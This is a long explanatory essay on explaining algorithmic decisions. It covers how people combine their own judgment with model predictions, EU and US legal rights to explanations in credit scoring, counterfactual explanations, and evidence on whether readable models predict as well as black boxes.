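Knowing a model's inputs should help people adjust its prediction for facts the model lacks. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong tested this in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. In their online experiments, people predicted demand for 20 products with help from an algorithm, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

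They found that people tend to take a weighted average of their own estimate and the algorithm's, with roughly the same weights every time. Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. A manager estimates 140 for the first because they know about a promotion that will add 40 and that the algorithm doesn't account for. For the second, the manager has no extra information and roughly guesses 130.

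| | Algorithm | Manager's own estimate | Halfway between | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion the algorithm doesn't know about | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| No extra information | 100 | 130 | 115 | 100 |

The manager splits the difference, and so relies too much on the algorithm for the first product and too little on it for the second. Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate that this habit increased people's prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

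Telling people which inputs the algorithm used cut their errors by 25%, even though the algorithm remained a black box. A further change, encouraging people to start from the algorithm's prediction and adjust it only for their private information, cut errors by 34%. This is some of the best evidence that a little transparency can improve decisions.

The people in this experiment benefited from a list of inputs without needing them ranked. An agency that publishes an importance chart might therefore get much of the benefit by only listing the inputs. A list is less useful when the model's information partly overlaps with the person's, as when HART used the number of intelligence reports but not their contents.

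### Small studies, training and design

Few researchers test explanations on the people meant to use them, and those who do usually recruit only a small number. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of clinical decision support, most of which were small and over 80% of which used post-hoc explanations. In a review of 213 studies of cardiac models, cited by Haas and colleagues, almost half the studies didn't evaluate their explanations, and only 11% asked health professionals for feedback. Brown and colleagues describe their study, with 39 participants, as one of the largest of its kind to involve clinicians.

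Small studies that rely on ratings can produce impressive-looking percentages. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. The researchers present this as directly addressing the black-box problem. It shows that the cardiologists found the reports convincing, but the lay people who read written explanations for melanoma predictions also found them convincing when the predictions were wrong. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* is more cautious about a similar result. Five clinicians rated its SHAP charts highly, but the researchers warn that this is not evidence of clinical benefit.

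People's ratings of an explanation may sometimes reflect its real benefit. In Nicolson and colleagues' study, the participants who found the explanations helpful were also the ones whose accuracy improved most. But Nicolson and colleagues also cite an earlier study of prescribing in which doctors' ratings of an explanation did not correlate with its influence on their decisions, so a hospital can't assume that its staff know whether an explanation is helping them.

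There is little evidence so far that training solves the problem. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital gave nurses an hour of training on SHAP explanations of their shift schedules. Afterwards, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at the explanations, and those who looked more often tended to be more satisfied. The researchers acknowledge that satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look. They didn't test whether the nurses interpreted the importance rankings correctly, so the training may have increased use without improving understanding.

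The design of an explanation changes how people respond to it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students said they understood a simpler attribution method better than SHAP and trusted it more. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for format, because people mainly preferred text to charts. A developer could therefore make the same scores more convincing by writing them as sentences, whether or not the prediction is right.

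Having people make their own judgment before they see the model's is a more promising approach. Xu and colleagues compared participants who made a diagnosis first with participants who saw the model's diagnosis first. Final accuracy was about the same, but complete deference to the model tended to be more common among those who saw its diagnosis first. Among doctors given written explanations, it was 19 percentage points more common. Nicolson and colleagues also cite research in which making people stop and examine an explanation reduced over-reliance.

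If an agency asks officers for their own judgment first, and records it along with their final decision, it can also calculate how far they follow the model. It can then compare the cases where officers changed their minds with what happened later, to find out whether the model's advice made their decisions better or worse.

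## What must the person affected be told?

People affected by a prediction usually have less information than the officer or doctor who uses it. They can't rerun the model or compare their file with other people's, and often they see only the outcome. They may want to know whether the decision rested on a mistake, how to argue against it, or how to get a different one next time. European and American law give some of them a right to an explanation, but it may not help with all of these questions.

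### A phone contract for 10 euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in the court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by a scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the dispute on 27 February 2025, and its judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, is now the main authority on what someone in her position can ask for.

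CK's rights come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

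D&B told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This was in effect an importance chart with every bar the same height. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this explanation didn't let her understand how D&B had arrived at her score, and ruled that D&B had broken the GDPR. The Vienna city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, then decided that D&B had done enough, although it had told her nothing more.

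CK went back to court, and the Vienna court asked an expert what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included the data used, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, D&B would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information D&B had already given CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, even though the phone company had refused her based on D&B's assessment.

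The CJEU held that a person in CK's position can require the company to explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It didn't adopt the expert's list. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. If the Vienna court confirms that D&B used a different assessment from the one it showed CK, D&B must explain the difference.

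A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that this rule was incompatible with the GDPR.

### Would an importance ranking be enough?

The Court didn't rule on importance rankings, so the answer has to be inferred from what it did decide.

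| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data | Held |
| A complex formula or a list of every step is not enough | Held |
| It may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result | Suggested as an option |
| A general importance ranking is not enough | Inferred |
| An attribution such as SHAP is enough | Not decided |

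Some commentary treats the option in the third row as a duty. For example, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an academic blog post, includes it among the things a company must explain. The judgment says only that the Austrian court "could" find such information sufficiently transparent and intelligible. CDBF's Swiss commentary, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, keeps to that wording and also calls the method a good one.

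A company could reasonably argue that a ranking is enough. The Court cited official guidelines that allow a company to tell people in simple terms which criteria it relied on, without disclosing the full algorithm. The English text of the judgment also says that the person must be able to understand *which* of their data the company used, and a ranking lists those data.

But the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that people must be able to understand how their data were used as well as which data were used. The press release isn't binding, but its reading fits the ruling better. The Court wanted people to understand the reasons for a decision before they contest it, and a ranking that is the same for every applicant would have given CK nothing to contest.

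The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), took a similar view in a letter to the trade body for financial services firms two weeks after the judgment. It wrote that a general description will probably not be enough and that the answer must address the individual's case, and it warned that companies that break the rules can be fined. A regulator's letter can't settle the law, but a general ranking would very likely not be enough on its own.

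An attribution has a better chance, because it is short and concerns one person. LIME could still fail to satisfy the words "actually applied", because it describes a simplified copy of the model. Exact SHAP values avoid that problem, but they could mislead CK about how much a different address would have helped her.

### When a human makes the final decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing. If a human makes the final decision, the person affected may have a weaker claim to an explanation. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, calls this a paradox, because human oversight is meant to protect patients. In her example, a radiologist receives a probability of cancer and a heat map from a model, but can't tell the patient why the model gave that probability. Because the radiologist formally makes the diagnosis, the patient may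 have no right under Article 22 to find out.

Human involvement may also add very little. When a clinician goes along with a model's wrong prediction, as many did in the experiments described earlier, the decision still formally counts as human.

The CJEU closed part of this gap in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau. As *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen* describes, SCHUFA calculated scores but didn't decide whether to grant credit. A scoring company could therefore say it had made no decision, while the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked. According to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the Court held that scoring counts as an automated decision when the score plays a decisive part in whether someone gets a contract. Applicants keep their rights if a loan officer routinely follows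 the score, but might lose them if the officer really weighs it against other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not use the word "solely". It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers uses such as credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and parts of policing and justice. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

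A rejected job applicant could use this right even if a manager made the final choice. The employer might answer that the manager treated the score as one consideration among several. That answer would explain the system's role in the decision but not the score itself. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

Article 86 of the Act covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage. Most medical AI is high-risk for a different reason, which is that it belongs to a regulated medical device. Ankolekar's statement that the Act gives patients a legal basis for seeking explanations of medical recommendations made with AI is therefore too broad as a description of Article 86.

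It is also uncertain when Article 86 takes effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it may not have been postponed with them. But it depends on a system being high-risk, so organisations could argue that nobody can use it until the postponed rules apply. People can rely on it with more confidence from December 2027.

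### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law has a narrower rule that applies whether a human or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, either automatically or when the applicant asks. *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a bankers' forum, quotes the part of the regulation under which a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score.

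Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be sufficient even if the applicant never learns how long would have been enough.

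The interpretation also suggests two ways to choose reasons from a points score. For each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 90 and an applicant scores 75:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for all applicants | Average for those who just passed |
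|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 40 | 55 | 46 |
| Card balances | 35 | 45 | 47 |

When the applicant is compared with all applicants, the main reason is the short credit history, with a shortfall of 15 points against 10 for card balances. When the comparison is with people who just passed, the main reason is card balances, with a shortfall of 12 points against 6 for credit history. The applicant can pay down a card but can only wait for a credit history to get longer, so the lender's choice of comparison group affects whether the main reason helps the applicant.

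In a score that adds up points, these shortfalls are SHAP values with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the baseline. A random forest or boosted model has no points to compare, but a lender can calculate an attribution for the refused applicant, rank the factors that lowered the prediction, and translate the top few into reasons. Unlike a general importance ranking, these reasons are specific to the applicant. But they have the same weaknesses as the attributions, and could include a factor that made no difference to the refusal.

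The CFPB once took the position, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that a lender can't use a complex model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations are approximations and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders can't just choose the closest reason from a sample form if it doesn't reflect the real one.

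The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, lists no surviving CFPB guidance on refusal notices. In July 2026 a trade article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reported that the agency had issued guidance saying that using machine-learning models doesn't relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. This is much the same position as in the withdrawn 2022 circular, so the article is weak evidence of anything new.

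Lenders must still give refused applicants accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but none of the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concerns refusal notices. However, lenders now have less official guidance on how accurate an attribution has to be.

### The smallest change that would have altered the decision

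The CJEU's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result describes a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed these for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). To find one, a computer searches for the altered file *x*′ that minimises

cost(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) = the desired outcome

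where *x* is the person's actual file and *f* is the model. Recourse adds the condition that *x*′ must be feasible, meaning that the person could actually bring it about. A counterfactual explanation might tell a 24-year-old that the lender would have approved him at 31, but that wouldn't count as recourse.

The search works on any model that the lender can rerun, including a forest. It also provides something an attribution doesn't guarantee, which is a specific change that is certain to alter this model's prediction. But the answer depends on how the lender measures cost. One of Wachter and colleagues' measures is

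cost(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*′(*j*) − *x*(*j*)| / spread(*j*)

where spread(*j*) is a measure of how much predictor *j* typically varies in the data (its median absolute deviation).

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone whose debts are no more than twice their monthly income. The applicant doesn't know this. She earns €2,400 a month and owes €6,000, so the lender refuses her. Two answers are equally valid:

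| | Her file now | If she earned more | If she owed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,400 | €3,000 | €2,400 |
| Debts | €6,000 | €6,000 | €4,800 |
| Most she can owe | €4,800 | €6,000 | €4,800 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Under one answer she would need a 25% pay rise, and under the other she would need to repay €1,200. The first may be easier if she works part-time and her employer has offered her more hours. If she has savings but her pay is fixed, only the second is realistic.

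The formula can't account for any of this. If the spread is €800 for income and €2,000 for debts, the pay rise counts as a change of 0.75 and the repayment as 0.6, so the computer recommends the repayment, the smaller change. If the lender's other customers had more similar debts, with a spread of €1,500, the repayment would count as 0.8 and the computer would recommend the pay rise. The advice she gets would change even though nothing about her or the rule for approving loans had changed.

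### Objections to counterfactual advice

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan criticise both counterfactuals and American-style principal reasons in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). Both kinds of explanation highlight only a few factors, and the three researchers argue that choosing these factors is more subjective than it looks. The loan example illustrates one of the assumptions they object to, that the distribution of the training data is enough to make changes in different predictors comparable.

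They also object that a change in a recorded fact isn't an action. The applicant can't just "have €1,200 less debt"; she has to do something, and it may affect several facts at once. If she earns an extra €300 a month and uses it to pay off debt for two months, her income will be €2,700 and her debts €5,400, which is enough for approval. This requires only half the pay rise in the first answer, but a search that changes one fact at a time would miss it. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), respond by searching for actions instead of changes to the recorded facts, using a causal model of how each action affects the other facts. This is a good answer in principle, but lenders rarely have a reliable causal model of their applicants' lives.

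Following the advice may also have drawbacks that the lender doesn't see. Working more hours, for example, might mean the applicant has to pay for childcare. The lender would need to know much more about her life to give advice that suits her, so trying to respect her choices could mean intruding on her privacy. Researchers, including Mothilal, Sharma and Tan in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), have tried to reduce this problem by offering several suggestions that differ from one another. The applicant can then choose one without telling the lender why.

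But giving several answers reveals more about the model. If the applicant guesses that the rule is a straight line, she can work it out from the two answers in the table. A lender that wants to keep its model secret therefore has a reason to give only one answer, and Barocas and colleagues point out that nobody checks which one it picks. It might prefer one that benefits its own business, such as closing an account with a competitor.

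They also object that counterfactuals assume a stable model. The applicant might spend six months repaying €1,200 and find that the lender now uses a different rule. The lender could promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. Even if the model stays the same, overshooting can be a problem, because a tree might approve her at €3,000 a month and refuse her at €3,300. A yes-or-no counterfactual also doesn't show what interest rate she would have to pay.

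These objections mainly weaken the case for counterfactuals as advice about the future. Wachter and colleagues also wanted them to help people understand and contest decisions, and a change doesn't need to be feasible to do that. When Glenn Rodriguez found a wrong answer in his COMPAS file, he needed someone to show whether correcting it would lower his score. Insisting on feasible changes can also hide a problem. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex would turn a refusal into an approval, she has strong grounds for a complaint, but a search for recourse would never return that change.

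### SCHUFA publishes its score

In March 2026 SCHUFA, which says it holds data on about 68 million people, replaced the score it showed consumers with one they can calculate themselves (Fiedler, 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*). SCHUFA says the new score adds up points for twelve criteria to give a total between 100 and 999. The consumer guide Biallo (2026) reports that, according to SCHUFA, the criteria do not include age, origin, gender or name.

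For many decisions, companies don't yet see the same score as consumers, although SCHUFA says they do and calls its new score the world's first completely transparent credit score. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that about 25% of companies have switched from the older industry scores. SCHUFA expects about half of all customers to use the new score by the end of 2026. Banks can generally switch only after notifying their supervisor and getting approval. Until a lender switches, someone it refuses a loan may get an accurate and complete explanation of a score that the lender didn't use. Similarly, the score D&B showed CK didn't match the assessment that led to her refusal.

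Complaints have continued since the change. vzbv analysed cases that consumer advice centres recorded from March to May 2026. Advisers had picked out particularly striking cases, so the analysis can't show how common the problems are. Several people's ratings had dropped although their finances hadn't changed, and SCHUFA sent general replies when they asked why. One man with over €300,000 in available funds and no debts scored 695. To explain a drop from the old score, SCHUFA would need to explain how it calculated that score as well as publish the new formula.

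Other people understood the criteria and objected to them. One objected to losing points for switching to cheaper providers. Another complained that the age of a person's oldest credit card counts against young people and anyone who has never needed one, even though age itself isn't a criterion. A 22-year-old said the score treated normal features of his stage of life as signs of risk. Being able to follow the calculation didn't persuade these people that it was fair, but because they could see what had lowered their scores, they had much more to argue with than an importance ranking would have given them.

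The advice people can draw from the score isn't always good for them either. Some told advisers they felt forced to plan contracts and changes of provider around the score. Barocas and colleagues raised this problem with advice that considers only the decision at hand.

vzbv also asks how people will find out what effect a score had on whether they got a loan or a phone contract, which the points table can't tell them. A new German law on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, applies from November 2026. Blasek (2025) summarises a draft from February 2024 that would have required scoring companies to disclose the data they used and the weights of the criteria with the most influence on the score. That is close to an importance ranking. The draft predates the CJEU's judgment in CK's case, and whatever the final law requires, a company making automated decisions will still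 have to explain the individual result.

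## Can a model that people can follow predict as well?

An agency would have little reason to use a model people can't follow if one they can follow predicted equally well. Rudin argues that agencies can usually find such a model, at least when they predict from tables of facts about people.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin's central claim is that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of convictions, and analysts have prepared them well. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and credit. This is useful testimony, but she specialises in building readable models, and her experience isn't a survey. To explain the pattern, she suggests that if the data allow a large Rashomon set, at least one model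 in it is probably simple. She presents this as an unproven theory.

She adds that understanding a model can help people make it more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. The researchers improved their predictions much more by interpreting the results, which helped them find and fix problems in the data. Comparing algorithms only on fixed data leaves out this benefit.

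Rudin also argues that a black box needs a separate explanation, which may misdescribe the model or leave out too much. She acknowledges that a readable model takes more work to build, because finding the best short list of rules is a hard computational problem and experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field. But she thinks the extra work is worth doing to avoid a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

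She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would only require developers to report how accurate readable models are on the same problem. Both proposals assume that readable models will often be about as accurate as black boxes, so that claim needs the most evidence.

### Scoring one person by hand

Rule lists, points scores and explainable boosting machines (EBMs) are three common kinds of readable model. A hypothetical 22-year-old man with three prior offences serves as an example.

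Rudin's best-known example of a rule list comes from an algorithm called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County, Florida. The whole model, which predicts arrest within two years, is:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
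4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The man is too old for the first rule and meets the second, so the model predicts an arrest. The prediction stays the same if one of his three offences turns out to be a clerical error, but changes if two of them do. The officer in Philadelphia couldn't work out anything like this from the importance chart. The model also needs only three facts, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 3% of assessments will contain an error.

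An obvious weakness of the list is that its prediction switches to "no arrest" on the man's 24th birthday, even though nothing else about him changes that day. A model with so few rules has to use sharp cutoffs.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy the analyst will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1 in every 100 training cases. For the Broward County data, it found the best possible list in under a minute. Other algorithms apply the same idea to decision trees and count a tree's final groups instead of rules. This produces sparse trees, which are much smaller than the trees that older algorithms build one split at a time. Rudin says an older method might use 200 conditions where five would do.

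Points scores work more like a form. Suppose a score for arrest within two years looks like this:

| Recorded fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged under 25 | 2 |
| Aged 25 to 39 | 1 |
| One to three prior offences | 1 |
| Four or more prior offences | 3 |

A formula turns the total into a risk:

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(2 − total))

The 22-year-old gets 2 + 1 = 3 points, which is a risk of 73%. At 25 he would get 2 points, or 50%.

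Criminologists and doctors have written such scores by hand for about a century. An early one, from 1928, gave people points towards violating parole for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", so a score can be easy to read and still be prejudiced. Modern algorithms such as RiskSLIM choose the points from data. RiskSLIM minimises

(1/*n*) Σ log(1 + exp(−*y* × total)) + λ × number of facts that earn points

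where *y* is 1 for people who had the outcome and −1 for everyone else, and each fact's points must be a whole number from −10 to 10. The first part penalises totals that point the wrong way. The second keeps the form short. Analysts can also round the weights of an ordinary regression, but Rudin says this tends to give less accurate scores.

An EBM replaces the points with curves:

log-odds = starting value + Σ *f*(*j*) + Σ *f*(*j*, *k*)

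Here *f*(*j*) is the height of the curve for predictor *j* at this person's value, and *f*(*j*, *k*) is an extra amount for this person's pair of values on predictors *j* and *k*. Gradient boosting fits the curves, but each small tree may use only one predictor (or one pair). The trees that use only age therefore add up to a single curve for age, however many trees there are.

Suppose an EBM predicts a serious offence, which is rarer than an arrest. For the same man it might give these amounts:

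| Term | As recorded | If one offence is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Age 22 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Number of prior offences | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Age and prior offences together | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Total log-odds | −1.3 | −1.6 |
| Risk | 21% | 17% |

These amounts look like a SHAP attribution, but they are the ones the model itself uses to calculate the risk. Anyone with the curves can work out exactly how changing a fact changes the risk, which an attribution for a forest doesn't guarantee.

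An EBM with a term for the pair could also reproduce model A, the earlier example that predicts high risk when exactly one of two factors is present. It couldn't reproduce the version with three factors, because it has no terms for three predictors at once. An EBM will therefore lose accuracy where such combinations matter a lot.

### Early comparisons: COMPAS and credit

Rudin reports that the CORELS rule list had similar error rates to COMPAS on the Broward County data, although COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs. This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS. It is weaker evidence that a rule list would match other black boxes, such as a good random forest, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could follow the model if the company published it. Rudin does cite other research in which standard and readable machine learning methods predicted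 reoffending about equally well.

The FICO challenge of 2018 is a better test. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, asked entrants to build a black box that predicted who would default on credit, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model that people could read as a whole, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize. According to Rudin, readable models predicted as well as black boxes on the FICO data. But she competed in the challenge herself, and one credit data set can't settle the question.

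### Predicting serious violence in England and Wales

A much larger comparison comes from the UK's Ministry of Justice. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) covers 274,811 people who had at least one conviction and one full risk assessment before 2015. The researchers excluded people who died, were deported or spent at least 90% of the next nine years in custody. They tried to predict who would be convicted of serious non-sexual violence during those nine years. About 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted of such an offence.

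The researchers collected over 1,500 variables from probation, prison and police records and narrowed them to 142. For the main comparison, they used the 40 that added most to the predictions. They trained separate models for men and women because a combined model did badly for women.

They measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who later have the outcome, and recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags. If an agency lowers the score needed for a flag, recall rises and precision usually falls. Plotting precision against recall at every possible cutoff gives a curve, and the area under it is roughly the model's average precision. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that assigns scores at random gets a value equal to the overall rate of the outcome. This measure suits rare outcomes because it focuses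 on how many flags are right.

| Model for men, 40 predictors | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 0.140 ± 0.002 |
| EBM | 0.139 ± 0.002 |
| Logistic regression | 0.137 ± 0.003 |
| EBM without prison records | 0.133 ± 0.002 |
| Random scores | 0.045 |

The black box had no clear advantage over the EBM. The EBM beat logistic regression in a statistical test, but the test compared results from five overlapping sets of training data, which tends to exaggerate certainty. Setchi and colleagues call the differences between the three methods small, and they found similar results for women and for other numbers of predictors.

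Adding prison records improved the predictions about three times as much as replacing the regression with an EBM. For example, men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. The probation service's current tool for predicting serious violence doesn't use such incidents. An agency that wants better forecasts may therefore gain more from better data than from a more complex algorithm, as Rudin found in New York.

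None of the models predicted well enough for a flag to mean that a crime was likely. When Setchi and colleagues tested the EBMs on new cases, with a threshold similar to the current tool's, 18 in every 100 flagged men were later convicted (precision 0.180), as were about 1 in 22 flagged women (0.045). The study's text gives "1 in 15" for women, apparently by averaging the results for the new cases with those for the cases used to build the model. Both figures for women are uncertain because the test data included only about 70 women who were later convicted.

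The EBM for men classified 93.5% of new cases correctly, slightly fewer than a model that flagged nobody would have. Its published accuracy and precision imply that, in the data used to build it, the model flagged about 4% of men, including roughly one in six of those later convicted of violence.

The Guardian reported in April 2025 that the UK was creating a tool "to identify people most likely to kill". The Ministry of Justice replied that the work was only research and had not led to a tool in use. Setchi and colleagues recommend that the ministry consider EBMs for its next generation of tools. They value being able to inspect the curves and correct them by hand, as the pneumonia researchers wanted to do with asthma.

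But their report doesn't show the curves. Its summary chart ranks 14 groups of variables by mean absolute SHAP value, and it comes from a different EBM with 100 predictors. The text gives the direction of a few effects, such as the higher risk among young men. Nobody could use the chart to score a person, and a chart for a black box would look much the same. A readable model helps outsiders only if its developers publish the curves.

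### Suicide risk after a mental health visit

Complex models have often been tested in medicine, where hospitals hold far more detail about each person. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors does not improve health records-based suicide risk prediction*, Shortreed, Walker and colleagues (2023) used data from 25.8 million mental health visits by 3.1 million people in the United States. They compared an existing logistic regression, which had about 100 predictors, with random forests, neural networks and combinations of models that used about 1,500. The extra predictors described the timing of diagnoses, prescriptions and treatment over five years.

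The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a visit followed by the outcome than to one that wasn't. The best combination raised the AUC by between 0.006 and 0.020 over the old regression, depending on the outcome and the type of visit. For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, it rose from 0.848 to 0.858. For suicide deaths, a random forest on its own did worse than the regression.

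A small gain in AUC can still matter with so many patients. If clinicians acted on roughly the riskiest 1% of specialist visits, the regression would catch 16.0% of the visits followed by an attempt, and the best combination would catch 18.2%. The difference is about 660 of the 29,910 such visits in the test data, though the combination also flagged slightly more visits overall.

The regression's predictions were also too high for the people at highest risk. In the top 1% of specialist visits, its average predicted risk of an attempt was 14.9%, but attempts followed only 10.4% of visits. The combination predicted 12.3%, and the actual rate was 11.1%. This error matters to a clinician who reads the number as a probability, but not to one who only wants to know which patients to call first.

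Shortreed and colleagues conclude that the small improvement may not justify the extra work of running a complex model in a hospital's records system. That seems reasonable, since someone has to program every predictor and keep it up to date. But their study supports simpler models more than it supports readable ones. They point out that even a regression becomes complex as predictors are added, and few clinicians could keep track of 100 weights.

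### Another look at the Philadelphia forest

The Philadelphia murder study seems to give the opposite result. Berk and colleagues reported that their random forest correctly identified 137 of the 322 homicide cases in the training data, while their logistic regression identified one.

But only the forest seems to have had the officials' ten-to-one cost ratio built in. A regression gives each person a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be for a flag. The usual bar is 50%, which almost nobody will reach when only 1.1% of people have the outcome. If missing a murderer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the bar should be much lower. Flagging a person whose probability is *p* is worthwhile when

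10 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*)

which works out as *p* above 1/11, or about 9%.

The comparison looks very different if each missed case counts as 10 and each false alarm as 1:

| | Missed homicide cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 185 | 1,764 | 3,614 |
| Logistic regression | 321 | 1 | 3,211 |
| Flag nobody | 322 | 0 | 3,220 |

By the officials' own ratio, the forest did worse than flagging nobody. Berk and colleagues had adjusted it to make roughly ten false alarms for each missed case, which is not the same as minimizing the total harm from both errors. Officials could still have had good reasons to prefer the forest, because they thought the services given to wrongly flagged people might be useful anyway. A false alarm may therefore have been less than a tenth as bad as a missed case.

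The table doesn't show that the regression was the better model either, since it flagged only two people. A fair test would flag the 1,901 people the regression ranked as highest risk, the same number the forest flagged, and count how many of the 322 homicide cases were among them. Berk and colleagues didn't report that figure. The forest might well predict better, because risk doesn't fall steadily with age. But an EBM can learn that pattern too, so even if the forest clearly outperformed the regression, that wouldn't show that Philadelphia needed a black box.

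### Evidence of a real trade-off

Some studies find that readable models predict worse. *Machine learning with real-world HR data* (2024) used three years of monthly records on about 20,000 employees of a German federal agency to predict who would resign within six months. Fewer than 1 in 100 records were followed by a resignation in that time. It measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for a model that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

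| | Random forest | Single decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Resignations caught | 598 | 171 |
| Share of resignations caught | 52% | 15% |
| Share of flags that were right | 18% | 23% |

The other readable models, including two linear ones, scored below 0.12. Two earlier studies of resignations had found almost no gap. The researchers suggest that this was because those studies used artificial data, which lack the complications of real workplaces. In the German data, for example, risk fell with age among men but rose among women.

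The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the forest also flags far more people than the tree. The table's figures imply about 3,300 flags for the forest and about 740 for the tree. A tree that flagged as many people as the forest would catch more resignations, though more of its flags would be wrong. The readable models named in the study are also older types. An EBM could have learned the different age patterns for men and women as a pair term. The study shows that a straight line or a single tree can be too simple, as Breiman also thought, but it doesn't show how well newer readable models would have done.

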